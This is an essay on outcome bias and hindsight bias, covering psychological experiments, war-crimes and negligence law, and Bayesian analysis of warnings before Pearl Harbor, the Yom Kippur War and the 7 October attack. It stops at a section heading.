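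Clear rules could help a reviewer judge a decision against the rule instead of by its result. *Hindsight wisdom* (1995) tested this with Israeli officers and six versions of two military cases. Clear norms reduced the influence of the outcome on what the officers said they would do themselves, but the study did not confirm a similar effect on how they evaluated the decision. If this holds in general, clearer rules of engagement may improve officers' decisions without making later inquiries fairer.

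Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, gave laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience descriptions of military decisions with different results, particularly in the harm done to civilians. Participants generally showed outcome bias, but expertise reduced it somewhat, and people with operational experience may have been less susceptible than the lawyers. Broude and Levy are tentative about this last finding, so it only modestly supports putting combat veterans on a panel.

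Outcome bias is the *difference* between ratings after good and bad results, so a reviewer who approves of everything shows none. Someone who has made such decisions himself may judge them more accurately because he remembers how confusing they were, or he may simply side with the person under investigation. A test of outcome bias alone cannot distinguish accuracy from partiality. This matters in practice because many states investigate possible violations through their own military procedures, and *Whose perception of justice?* points out that international law gives them very little explicit guidance on how to do it.

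Even unbiased experts may disagree about the decision itself. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople to apply this principle of proportionality. The experts and officers responded to the right factors and understood the principle in the abstract, while the laypeople did less well. But neither the experts nor the officers reached a reasonable level of agreement about actual cases.

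Expertise therefore seems to help people more in recognising what matters than in agreeing on how much it matters. If competent officers disagree about an attack before it happens, an investigator cannot establish fault just by showing that he would have called it off. He also has to show that the decision fell outside the range that reasonable officers could defend.

### Why a bad result leads to blame

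Baron and Hershey thought that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, so that a death in surgery makes the risk of death seem more important. When 41 students rated the importance of such arguments, they rated the arguments for operating relatively higher after a success, but only when a physician had made the decision about surgery. The pattern did not appear when the patient made that decision or when a physician decided whether to order a test. Attention to arguments can therefore be only part of the explanation.

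Hindsight bias could be another part, because a critic who thinks a disaster was likely will also think that the person in charge should have seen it coming. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined this reasoning in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood, so she spends the money for temporary barriers on new kitchens for the workers. Some participants read that the river stayed low. Others read that an unexpected downpour flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children.

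People who read about the flood thought that it had been more probable, that Ms Russel had been more negligent, and that she deserved more blame and much more punishment. They also thought she had less reason to expect a dry year, which, according to a statistical analysis, made them more inclined to say that she should have been aware of the risk. Once Kneer and Skoczeń took these two answers into account, the remaining effect of the flood on blame was not statistically significant. But perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of the effect on punishment, and the rest seemed to come directly from the deaths.

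This kind of analysis relies on correlations between answers, so it cannot prove that one judgment caused the next. Kneer and Skoczeń got stronger evidence by changing people's estimates of the probability. They tried three methods, and the table shows how large a difference (*d*) the flood still made after each.

| Judgment | No remedy | Estimated the risk before learning the ending | Read both possible endings, then learned which was real | Heard an expert put the risk at 5% |
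|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | Not significant | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | Not significant | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Asking people to estimate the risk beforehand made no statistically reliable difference. Reading both endings helped more, especially with punishment, where the effect in that experiment's comparison group was *d* = 1.22. Giving people the expert's figure removed most of the effect on perceived probability and roughly halved the effects on blame and punishment.

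That finding suggests that hindsight bias accounts for much of the blame that follows a bad outcome, but the share seems to vary by case. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection to test his car, the expert's figure reduced the outcome's effects on blame and punishment by only about a quarter. The expert's figure probably didn't remove all of the hindsight bias, since more than half of the participants in the flood experiment still put the probability above 5%.

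Nobes (2023) found that people assign more blame after a bad outcome mainly because they see the person as more negligent, but left open whether this is hindsight bias or a rational use of the outcome as evidence.

Philosophers call the wider puzzle *moral luck*, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s. Suppose two drivers are equally careful, but a child runs in front of one of the cars and dies. If people are responsible only for what they can control, as Kant held, the drivers are equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, found that most people assign equal blame when they compare such cases directly, contrary to what philosophers have often assumed. The ratings differ widely when separate groups judge the two cases, but the difference mostly disappears when the same person judges both. Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the side-by-side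 comparison with 84 participants, who judged two farmers. More than 60% gave both farmers the same rating for blame, but only 49% did so for punishment. For most people, then, blaming the unlucky person more seems to be a mistake by their own standards, though many do think that punishment should depend on the harm. A minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more, and majority opinion cannot settle the philosophical dispute.

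The success of the expert witness offers some hope for inquiries, but his 5% figure was written into the experiment's scenario. After a real disaster, the expert usually knows what happened too, and the anaesthesiologists' ratings show how much that can affect a specialist's judgment. His estimate is more trustworthy if he bases it on records made before the event or on how often such events occur.

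### What the effects of an attack can prove

Courts do not always have to ignore the outcome, because some crimes require a particular one, as manslaughter requires a death. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, calls these result crimes and contrasts them with conduct crimes, which consist of an act and a state of mind. Corn, a former head of the US Army's law of war branch, points out that almost all war crimes concerning the choice of targets are conduct crimes.

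The crime of causing excessive civilian harm, for example, depends on what a commander knew when he launched an attack, not on the harm that followed. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, he is guilty if he knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm, even if the missile fails to explode. If he reasonably expected little harm, he is not guilty, even if the attack kills many civilians. The prosecution has to prove that he intended to attack civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. Proving carelessness is not enough, though a national court may be able to punish recklessness or gross negligence under its own law.

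Commanders rarely admit to such intentions, so prosecutors have to infer them, and the effects of an attack are often the only evidence the public has seen. Corn accepts that the effects are relevant and may justify an investigation or a charge. He objects to treating them as conclusive, because photographs of a ruined street don't show what the commander thought was there or what else he could have done. In Finnmark, the effects proved that Rendulic meant to destroy the province, which he didn't deny, but they could not show whether he believed a Soviet army was about to arrive.

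How much a court can infer from an attack's effects depends on the charge. Corn thinks a court may conclude that a commander intended to hit civilians if the shells hit an area where nothing could plausibly have been a military target and nothing suggests a genuine mistake. It is harder to infer that he knowingly caused *excessive* harm, because that depends on the military advantage he expected, which the damage does not show. Corn gives the example of an enemy field kitchen in a school full of children. The kitchen is a lawful target, but if the commander knows about the children and expects to kill or wound dozens of them, the harm is so out of proportion to the advantage that a court could infer he knew it was excessive. This inference rests on what he knew before he fired, so it would be just as strong if the children had happened to be out that day.

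The trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shows how much surrounding evidence can matter. In 1995 he ordered his artillery to attack the city of Knin. Prosecutors at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the order as strong evidence that he meant to shell civilians, since a whole city is not a lawful target. His artillery commander testified that they had already selected military targets in Knin, and that he understood the order to mean those targets.

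The trial judges then relied heavily on where the shells had landed. They treated impacts more than 200 metres from a known military target as evidence of an unlawful attack, and convicted him in 2011. The appeal judges found no adequate basis for the 200-metre figure and acquitted him the next year, by three votes to two. Impact points can be good evidence of where gunners aimed, but only if the court knows how accurate the guns were and what targets the gunners believed were there.

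Corn recommends looking for evidence of the commander's attitude outside the attack itself. This includes what he had been told about the enemy, whether he took precautions to protect civilians, whether similar incidents had happened under his command, and whether he investigated them. Much of this evidence dates from before the attack, so investigators can assess it without relying on the result. But they usually start looking only after an attack has gone badly, and they may then read an ordinary lapse in the records as a sign of indifference.

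## When is the outcome evidence that the decision was bad?

Courts let prosecutors infer a commander's intentions from the effects of an attack, so they accept that an outcome can be evidence about the decision behind it. They are generally right, because bad decisions lead to accidents more often than good ones do. An accident therefore makes it more likely that someone decided badly. How much more likely depends on how common bad decisions are and how much more often they lead to accidents.

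Suppose that 1,000 people operate dangerous machines and 100 of them are reckless. If 10% of the reckless operators and 1% of the careful ones have accidents, there will be ten accidents among the reckless operators and nine among the 900 careful ones. An investigator who knows only that a particular operator had an accident should raise his estimate of the chance that this operator was reckless from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%.

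Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds that the operator was reckless start at 1 to 9. An accident is ten times as probable with a reckless operator as with a careful one, so the odds become 10 to 9.

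An accident is strong evidence of recklessness, but an investigator who blamed every operator who had one would be wrong about nine of the 19 and would miss the 90 reckless operators who had none. The probability that an operator who had an accident was reckless also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2% of operators were reckless, an accident would raise that probability to just 17%.

### What a record of the decision changes

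The investigator uses the accident as evidence because he did not see what the operator did. Suppose being reckless means skipping a safety check, and each machine logs whether its operator did the check. This operator's log shows that he did. The table gives the chance that he skipped it anyway, depending on how often such logs are wrong.

| What the investigator has | Chance of recklessness, ignoring the accident | Chance of recklessness, given the accident |
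|---|---|---|
| No log | 10% | 53% |
| A log that is wrong 10% of the time | 1.2% | 11% |
| A log that is wrong 1% of the time | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| A log that is never wrong | 0% | 0% |

As long as there is any doubt about what the operator did, the accident multiplies the odds that he was reckless by ten. But a more reliable log leaves less doubt, so the accident changes the probability of recklessness less. If a log that is never wrong shows that he did the check, he is one of the nine careful people who had an accident anyway, and the accident is not evidence against him. The accident also adds little if a reliable log shows that he skipped the check. If the log is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that he was reckless is 92% before considering the accident and 99% after.

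These figures hold only if errors in the log are unrelated to accidents. An investigator should trust a log less if the operator could have altered it after the accident.

Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that jurors can reasonably use an accident to judge what a defendant knew if he may have been in a position to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything he knew. The outcome then substitutes for the missing information, so it adds nothing if the court can learn all of that information another way.

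### The unarmed driver

American courts disagree about whether juries should hear such evidence. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) opens with *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 federal appeals case. A police officer approached a car whose passenger fitted the description of a man who had just robbed a shop. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The officer described a "quick movement", as if the driver were going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver turned out to be unarmed.

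Most of the judges held that the driver's lack of a gun was irrelevant, because a jury must not know more than the officer did when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin's reasoning favours the dissenters. An unarmed man is presumably less likely than an armed one to move as though he were drawing a gun, so the lack of a gun is some evidence against the officer's account.

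A clear video of the movement would make the missing gun much less useful as evidence, though perhaps not worthless, because people on the scene can notice things that a recording does not convey. Wittlin gives the example of a woman who says she acted in self-defence because a man's face and posture convinced her that he was about to stab her. Even with a photograph of that moment, jurors may be poor judges of what she could read in his face, so whether he had a knife is relevant.

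A minor harm can be stronger evidence of a bad decision than a serious one. A surgical sponge left inside a patient may cause only some discomfort, but it is much stronger evidence of negligence than a fatal heart attack after an operation. Heart attacks also follow good surgery, but competent teams hardly ever leave sponges behind. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, courts allow juries to infer negligence from accidents of this kind without proof of exactly what went wrong.

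Jurors also need to start from a sensible base rate. Some legal scholars argue that a civil jury should start with even odds that the defendant is at fault. Wittlin argues that jurors should start from how common such wrongdoing is in the population and then adjust for the injury. In the example of the 1,000 operators, a juror who starts from the true base rate of 10% arrives at a 53% probability of fault after learning of the accident, while one who starts from even odds arrives at 91%. A military inquiry that starts by assuming that fault is as likely as not would make the same mistake.

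### What was probable, what someone believed and what was reasonable

Suppose a toaster explodes. The owner may want to know how dangerous that model was, whether the manufacturer knew about the danger, and whether it was reasonable to sell the toaster. The explosion is stronger evidence on some of these questions than on others.

A bad outcome is most directly evidence of how dangerous something was. Dangerous toasters explode more often than safe ones, so after an explosion, anyone who did not already know the risk should raise their estimate of it. Sanchirico compares this to concluding that a horse is fast because it won a race.

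The explosion is weaker evidence of what the manufacturer believed. Sanchirico proposes an experiment that makes this clear. One urn contains 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another contains 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick an urn, shows one group a ball from it, and puts the ball back. A second group knows this but does not see the ball. The experimenter then draws a red ball from the same urn in front of both groups. The second group has to estimate how confident the first group was, before this draw, that the urn was mostly red.

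The first group should have been 75% confident that the urn was mostly red if its ball was red, and 25% confident if its ball was black. Before the public draw, the second group should consider both colours equally likely for that ball, so its best estimate of the first group's confidence is 50%. Seeing a red ball in the public draw raises the chance that the urn is mostly red from 50% to 75%. This raises the chance that the first group also saw a red ball to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, and the best estimate of that group's confidence to 0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 25%, or about 56%. The second group should therefore raise its own confidence that the urn is mostly red by 25 percentage points, but its estimate of the first group's confidence by only about six.

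The outcome cannot show whether a choice was reasonable given what the person knew about the risk. Wittlin gives the example of a father who bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. A court might call the bet imprudent, but it has to give the same answer whether he wins or loses.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In all these examples, people learn from the outcome because they did not know something about the risk or the decision. *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (Hedden 2019) argues that hindsight can also be useful to a reviewer who has all the evidence the decision-maker had.

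Let *S* be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the evidence available beforehand supported some claim *H*, such as "the train will derail". A reviewer who is unsure of *S* can have an expected value for it, E(*S*). On one of Hedden's definitions, the reviewer shows hindsight bias if E(*S* | *H*) > E(*S*), meaning that learning that the train derailed raises the reviewer's estimate of how strongly that evidence supported a derailment. This definition counts any increase as hindsight bias, while Fischhoff used the term only for overestimates. A psychologist can therefore reply that a justified increase was never a bias. The substantive disagreement is about how much of the increase found in experiments is justified.

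Hedden has two arguments. One is about evidence that the reviewer has not seen:

1. A reviewer rarely has all the evidence that people on the spot had. A railway employee of many years has seen things that no summary can convey.
2. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.
3. So if the train derails, the reviewer should think it more likely that the unseen evidence pointed to a derailment.

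The claim that evidence usually points towards the truth is plausible for railways, but less so for war. Hedden grants that his conclusion would be reversed if a demon were systematically planting misleading evidence. An enemy preparing a surprise attack tries to plant such evidence. If he is good at it, the attack may be a reason to think that the defenders' evidence had pointed away from one.

The other argument applies even if the reviewer has seen everything:

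1. People cannot always be certain how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion.
2. Conclusions with strong support turn out to be true more often than conclusions with weak support.
3. So if a conclusion turns out to be true, a reviewer who was unsure should think that the evidence supported it more strongly than he had estimated.

Hedden illustrates this with a researcher who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten part of a statistical formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, the other gives 0.1%, and he has no idea which is correct. If he then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, he should be almost certain that the 99.9% version is correct. He has learned from the outcome how to interpret the data he already had.

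Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* makes a similar argument by comparing ideal reasoning to an expert. If a layman learns that an excellent lawyer with the same documents is confident that a ruling was legal, he should become more confident of it too. He should become at least as confident if he learns that ideal reasoning from the documents leads to that conclusion. If learning A should make someone more confident of B, then learning B should make him more confident of A. So if the layman learns that the ruling was legal, he should become more confident that the documents supported that conclusion all along.

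One objection is that a perfectly rational person would already know what any evidence supports, so he could learn nothing about that from the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner should have doubts if he learns that his coffee contains a drug that causes 99% of people to make errors without noticing. He adds that even if the objection succeeds, it shows only the already familiar fact that people are not perfect reasoners.

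Bronfman also considers the complaint that it is unfair to criticise a prediction using a fact the predictor could not have known. This would be a good objection to changing the standard for judging the predictor. But a reviewer can reread the evidence because of the outcome and still apply the same standard. If a derailment convinces the reviewer that the track reports were more alarming than he first thought, he should be able to point to the alarming passages.

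### How large an increase is justified?

The outcome often justifies only a small change in how a reviewer reads the earlier evidence. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the warnings before an attack supported a 20% or a 40% chance of it, so his estimate is 30%. The attack was twice as probable if 40% was right, so once it happens he should think 40% is twice as likely as 20% to be the correct figure. His new estimate is ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 40%, or about 33%.

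Suppose a reviewer treats *S* as the chance he would give the event if he knew how to read the evidence. Learning that the event happened then justifies raising his estimate by the variance of his possible values for *S* divided by their average. He should not change his estimate if he has no doubt about how to read the evidence, but he can raise it considerably if he has a lot of doubt.

This formula gives a rough test of Fischhoff's 1975 results. His readers divided 100% among four endings, so those who didn't know the ending gave each one 25% on average. Readers who believed an ending had happened gave it 10.8 points more. That increase would be reasonable for someone who thought the passage equally likely to support a probability of about 9% or about 41%, and it isn't absurd to be that unsure about 150 words on an unfamiliar war. The 23.4-point rise for the British victory is harder to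 defend, because the reader would have to think probabilities of about 6% and about 62% equally likely to be right.

Hedden calls his defence "partial". He accepts that people may raise their estimates too much, or for bad reasons such as wanting to protect their self-esteem.

### Remembering one's own forecast

A related argument is that people can have good reason to exaggerate how confident they used to be. An analyst who gave an attack a 60% chance may not be sure that the number reflected what he really thought. If he trusts his own judgment, he expects to have been more confident about events that happened than about events that didn't. When the attack comes, he should therefore raise his estimate of how confident he had been. The argument does not apply if he knows exactly what he thought, or if he believes his opinions were unrelated to the truth.

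Critics object that this assumes he had a true opinion apart from the number he gave. When an experimenter asks what he predicted, the correct answer is 60%, whatever happened later. Sanchirico similarly defends using outcomes to judge what others knew, but not to judge what one would have thought without knowing the outcome.

The argument is more convincing for an analyst who has forgotten his forecast and has to guess what it was. But if he judges the quality of his forecasts correctly, his guesses should be right on average. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of President Nixon's trips, people's memories erred consistently towards what they believed had happened, so they seem to have overestimated how well they had predicted the trips' outcomes.

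### Do the experiments already allow for this?

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) replies that psychologists often recognise Hedden's two points, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. He concludes that there is still ample evidence for both biases.

The history of the field supports Gerken's claim that psychologists knew about the problem. Baron and Hershey guarded against it in their 1988 experiments, and in 1992 they criticised other studies of judgment by outcomes for failing to show that such judgment was biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that researchers could study it without settling whether it was biased.

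The precautions may not always have worked. Sanchirico points out that people reading about a physician might still assume that he knew more about his patient than the short description included, or had learned something relevant in medical school. The patient's death would then have given them some reason to think less of him.

The false endings in Fischhoff's experiment could not have been a reliable guide to what the passage supported, but his readers had no reason to suspect them. A person can respond sensibly to false information, so the experiment does not show that the readers were unreasonable to let an ending they believed affect their reading.

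Kneer and Skoczeń tested whether the effect is a bias by having participants compare two farmers, only one of whom suffered a flood. About 80% gave the two farms the same objective probability of flooding, to within five points, although separate groups who each read about one farm had given different figures. Kneer and Skoczeń took this as evidence that the separate groups had made a mistake. But people who update rationally would also give both farms the same probability, because if the farms are identical, a flood at one is equally strong evidence about the risk at the other. Someone who reads about only one farm can't make this comparison, and the flood may be their best evidence of how dangerous the river was.

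The clearest tests use odds that everyone can calculate. Wittlin cites an experiment by Kelman, Fallas and Folger in which learning the outcome did not change people's estimates if they could easily work out the probability beforehand. Hedden's argument predicts this, since such people can learn nothing more about the odds from the outcome. The finding also suggests that hindsight bias depends on uncertainty about what the evidence supported.

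People can show outcome bias even when they can learn nothing about a decision from its outcome. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had some participants spend money to improve another player's chance of winning a prize. The other player saw exactly how much their partner had spent, chance decided the result, and the player could then pay to punish the partner. Players who lost punished their partners as if they had made 1.4 standard deviations less effort. People with no stake in the game, who also saw the effort and the result, were just as biased.

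When the players had to decide on a punishment before learning the result, the punishment depended twice as much on effort as when they knew the result. Yet nearly 90% chose to see the result first if it was free, and 30% paid to see it. Brownback and Kuhn also asked outsiders who had seen one round to guess the player's average effort over all the rounds. The outsiders guessed lower if the player had been unlucky, although luck had nothing to do with effort. They may have been following a habit from everyday life, where effort is usually hidden and results are some evidence of it.

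Rewarding people by results can encourage bad decisions. Loewenfeld studied this with pairs of lotteries in which the better one usually pays less. For example, in three equally likely cases, one lottery might pay $4, $1 and $2 respectively, while the other pays $1, $2 and $3. The first is better because both are equally likely to pay $1 or $2, but its highest payoff is $4 rather than $3. Yet it pays less than the other in two of the three cases. An agent who gets a bonus for beating the alternative therefore has a reason to choose the worse lottery.

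These results weaken any defence of outcome bias, but they leave open how much hindsight is justified when the evidence is incomplete or hard to interpret, as it usually is after a disaster. Hedden thinks that hiding outcomes from jurors, or training them to resist hindsight, may make their judgments less accurate. Sanchirico warns that jurors may learn too little from outcomes when they reason about what a defendant knew, and that hindsight bias could partly correct for this. If they already learn enough, the bias would lead them to blame people who could not have known. An investigator can ignore the accident without losing anything if he has a complete and reliable log of what the operator did, but if he has no log, the accident is his best evidence.

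## Why do the warnings look clear after a disaster?

After a surprise attack, investigators usually have thousands of records to read, and some seem to show exactly what was coming. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor explains why these stand out afterwards by distinguishing *signals*, the information that points to the coming event, from *noise*, the other information mixed in with them. Before the attack, officers receive both in the same stream of reports, rumours and intercepted messages. Afterwards, readers know what to look for and the rest stops seeming relevant, much as being told how the Gurkha war ended changed which facts Fischhoff's students thought important. "After the event, of course, a signal is always clear," Wohlstetter wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

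### Who knew what before Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter did not think the Americans had been short of information. They had broken a Japanese code in a project known as Magic, and by late November 1941 leaders in Washington had concluded that war was imminent, but they did not know when or where it would start. In the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, traced what each commander had known. Walter Short commanded the army in Hawaii and was responsible for defending Kimmel's fleet in port. The table lists four pieces of information that look like signals today, each with another reading that would have been reasonable then.

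| Information | Who had it | What else it could have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with Japan had stalled, and Japan might attack at any moment | Washington, Kimmel and Short | An attack on the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula, or Borneo, all of which the warning of 27 November mentioned |
| Japanese agents in Hawaii had orders to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor | Washington | Japan wanted to know if the fleet was about to sail |
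| Nobody had picked up radio signals from several Japanese carriers for over two weeks | Kimmel, but not Short | The carriers were in home waters, or on their way to South-East Asia |
| Carriers could attack a fleet in harbour, as the British had shown at Taranto in 1940 | Naval officers generally | Japan had the means to attack Hawaii but no plan to do so |

Before Pearl Harbor, some reports suggested that Japan might attack Siberia or the Panama Canal instead, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, which made people less alert to new ones, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

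The signals were also scattered among people who misunderstood one another. On 27 November the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told Short to carry out reconnaissance. Short thought the order was a mistake, because the navy had taken over long-range air patrols from the army earlier that year. He replied with his plans against sabotage, and apparently nobody in Washington noticed that he had not mentioned reconnaissance. He assumed that the navy was flying the patrols, but does not seem to have asked Kimmel. Someone who reads all these messages together can see how they fit, which nobody did in 1941.

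### How reviewers judged Kimmel and Short

The first major inquiry, the Roberts Commission, accused both commanders of "dereliction of duty" in January 1942. It knew that Hawaii lacked equipment, but its report said this did not excuse the "failure to take appropriate measures with the means available". Two inquiries in 1944 put much more of the blame on Washington. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, an army board censured Marshall and another general for not keeping Short fully informed, while a naval court fully cleared Kimmel and blamed Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations. Congress's joint committee later found "errors of judgment".

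All of these reviewers knew about the attack, so hindsight alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Part of the reason may be that they knew different amounts about the Magic intercepts. The naval court made full use of the intercepts, so its members could see what Washington had not passed on to Kimmel. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that a commander saw every signal will judge him too harshly, even if the reviewer interprets each signal correctly.

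In 1995 Dorn concluded that responsibility should be "broadly shared", but he did not clear the commanders. They knew war was close and that Japan favoured surprise attacks, and Kimmel knew the navy had lost track of Japan's carriers. Kimmel had too few aircraft to patrol every direction for long, but Dorn argued that Kimmel could have patrolled some directions and used cruisers and destroyers as additional lookouts. Short's fighters needed four hours' notice, and the army kept its anti-aircraft ammunition some distance from the guns.

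Dorn admitted that better precautions might not have found the Japanese fleet or prevented the attack, and argued only that they could have reduced the losses, which included 2,403 dead. This criticism is less exposed to hindsight bias than the claim that Kimmel should have seen the attack coming, because it depends on the general danger of war rather than on picking out the right signals. But a critic who makes it must also accept that the commanders should have taken the same precautions even if the Japanese had attacked only the Philippines.

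After Dorn's review, the Senate voted to ask the president to advance the two men in rank on the retired list. The Pentagon still opposed the change, and a speaker in the Congressional Record (1999) cited Dorn's words about shared responsibility to argue against the Pentagon's position.

### Twenty-five false alarms

To judge how good a warning was, an investigator needs to know how often it appeared when no attack followed. Suppose that an attack comes in one week out of 200, and that a certain pattern of warnings appears in 80% of the weeks before attacks and in 10% of other weeks. Over 20,000 weeks, the numbers work out like this:

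| | Pattern appears | Pattern does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before an attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other weeks | 1,990 | 17,910 | 19,900 |

The pattern appears in 2,070 weeks, and an attack follows in 80 of them, or about 4%. The pattern is still useful, since it makes an attack about eight times as likely as it was before, but attacks are so rare that it is usually a false alarm.

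Historians of surprise attacks mostly study the top row of the table. Someone who examined all 100 attacks would find the pattern before 80 of them and might well call it a reliable warning. He would discover the 1,990 false alarms only if he also read the files from weeks without an attack, which few people have any reason to do. Choosing cases by their outcome can therefore make an ordinary warning look like an excellent one, even if the historian describes every case accurately.

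Some warnings that seemed to be false alarms may have been correct. If an enemy calls off an attack because the target is on alert, the defenders will think they prepared for nothing.

An army that responded to the pattern every time would go on alert about 21 times in 200 weeks, or nearly four years, and would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the attack. Alerts cost money and keep soldiers from training or taking leave. They can also show the enemy which of its activities the defenders can observe. Professor Azar Gat, writing for the Israeli security institute INSS, lists routine and the "cry wolf" syndrome among the reasons armies at peace are easier to surprise than armies already at war.

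Commanders still cannot ignore a 4% chance. On these figures, an alert is worthwhile if it would avert losses more than 26 times its cost, and a successful invasion could easily cause losses that large. A cheaper response, such as moving ammunition closer to the guns rather than sending a fleet to sea, is worthwhile at even lower odds. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that leaders should make plans that do not depend on an unmistakable warning.

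### Was it noise or bad analysis?

Wohlstetter's critics think her noise explanation excuses too much. Barnea (2025) writes in *Strategic Surprise* that later studies found that intelligence services had reliable warnings of several other surprises, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Chinese attack in Korea. The services misinterpreted these warnings because they held on to a mistaken view of the threat until the attack was under way.

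In the example of the 200 weeks, an analyst who is convinced that the enemy is deterred might put the chance of an attack in any week at one in 10,000 instead of one in 200. When the warning pattern appears, he correctly multiplies the odds by eight but still gets a chance of only 0.08%. If he explains every new sign as an exercise, he does not raise his estimate at all. He may be handling each report sensibly, so the error is hard to find unless someone questions his starting assumption.

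The two explanations lead to different remedies. If noise is the problem, even good analysts will often fail, and a country should prepare to be surprised. Gat takes this view and, in Barnea's summary, argues that Israel needs a larger standing army because every attempt by a state to achieve strategic surprise in the 20th century succeeded. Barnea prefers to reform the intelligence services, and points out that these services sometimes succeed. For example, the United States and Britain warned Ukraine of Russia's 2022 invasion, including its planned date, although the Ukrainian government disregarded the warning.

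Gat's record of unbroken success may be partly due to how cases come to light. An attacker who realises that the enemy has discovered his preparations can cancel the attack, and historians may never learn of the attempt.

### Yom Kippur, 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel by attacking on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, after the Egyptian army had spent days exercising along the Suez Canal. Israeli intelligence had assumed that the Arab states would not attack while they had no hope of defeating Israel, a belief later called "the conception". The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, drew attention to two reports by a junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov. He wrote them only days before the war, and he thought the exercises were meant to disguise preparations for an all-out assault (Jones and Pinfold, 2025, *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure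 on 7 October*).

Siman-Tov's reports are good evidence for Barnea's view because they show that an officer could interpret the exercises correctly without knowing what came next. But Egypt had also seemed to be preparing for war in the spring of 1973, when Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense and no attack came. That false alarm gave officers a reason to doubt the new warnings in October.

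An investigator also has to allow for the number of people who might have given a warning. Suppose that 20 analysts each have a 5% chance of writing an alarming report in any given month, whatever the enemy is doing. The chance that at least one does so in the month before an attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After the attack, that analyst will seem to have foreseen it. The investigator therefore has to examine the analyst's reasons and check whether he had written similar reports before.

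The commission recommended that the prime minister appoint an intelligence adviser, independent of the army, who could challenge the army's assessments. The first adviser resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and that the intelligence services would not cooperate. According to Barnea, nobody has held the post since.

### 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack of 1973, Hamas and its allies broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) reports that two weeks earlier the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had warned his staff in writing that the mistake of 1973 could happen again. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) finds many of the old patterns in the new failure, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy. Israelis remembered from 1973 that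 assumptions can be wrong, but they could not tell from that general lesson which of their assumptions about Hamas to give up.

This time Israel also had the enemy's plan. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony about the plan to a panel headed by retired general Roni Numa. Israeli intelligence found an outline in 2018 and a more detailed version, known as Jericho Wall, in May 2022. The plan called for a much larger assault than the army's Southern Command had prepared for. The command's most extreme scenario was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points.

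Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas wanted to build, not an attack it was about to launch. Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them, Sergeant "V", wrote shortly before the attack that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes both.

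Many people without V's evidence would have agreed with the lieutenant colonel. Jones and Pinfold report that the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller, had rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the Gaza fence. In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions, and they largely agreed that Hamas did not want a war. Their conclusion is evidence against the idea that anyone looking at the situation afresh would have seen the danger, though the teams may have shared the assumptions they were supposed to test.

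### The night before

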